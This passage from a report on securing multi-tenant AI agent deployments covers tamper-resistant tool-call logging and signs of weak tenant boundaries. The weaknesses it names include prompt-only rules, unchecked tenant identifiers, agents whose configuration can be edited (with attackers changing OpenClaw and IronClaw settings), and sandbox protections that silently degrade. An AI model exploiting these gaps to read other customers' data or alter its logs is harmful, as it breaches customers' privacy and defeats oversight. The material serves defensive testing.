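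*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also reports that NIST's cybersecurity center has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns log protection to the organization that deploys an agent. When several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them must keep their records consistent. In this crew, the company has both responsibilities.

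The record of each tool call needs enough detail to reconstruct the call. An example record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links the call to its session, user, plan and capability token, and to the version of the policy that allowed it. With these links, an investigator could find every call that used a given token after the agent changed its plan.

The crew's records should also include the sandbox's channel and the customer number the database applied. A log that identifies callers only by their credentials attributes a call to the wrong customer if someone else uses the credential. If a log lists only the tables a query touched, as in the system Baig and colleagues studied, a query filtered for the wrong customer looks the same as a correct one.

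Complete logs create a new risk because they can contain prompts, query results and personal data from all 50 customers. The company can reduce this risk by encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who may read the logs and deleting old records on a schedule. The test should also try to read, change and delete a marked log record from each sandbox.

### Signs of a boundary that exists only on paper

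Some weak boundaries are easy to spot before any test. The clearest sign is a system prompt instruction, such as "never use another customer's data", with no matching rule in code. Deleting that instruction from a test copy should not change any boundary test result. Changing the model should not change the results either, though it did for OpenClaw.

Another sign is an identifier that selects a customer's data without proving who is asking. OpenClaw's session key is one example, and a folder name or queue message label can have the same weakness. The tester can supply tenant 52's identifier from tenant 51's session and see whether the system checks it.

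A setting may not hold if the program it restricts can edit it. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, attackers changed the configuration of both OpenClaw and IronClaw, even though IronClaw was designed for security. A setting can also apply to only some of the agents. According to OpenClaw, its sandbox limits which sessions an agent inside it can read, but does not hide that agent's transcripts from agents outside. One agent without a sandbox can therefore expose the others' transcripts.

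Finally, a protection may depend on conditions that nobody checks. NVIDIA warns that NemoClaw's file restrictions fall back to weaker container settings on Linux kernels older than 5.13, and that its network policy doesn't apply if someone starts the agent outside the managed entry point. The configuration file would look the same whether or not these protections were working. The company should run its boundary test on the machines that serve customers and prevent sessions from starting on any machine that lacks a required protection.
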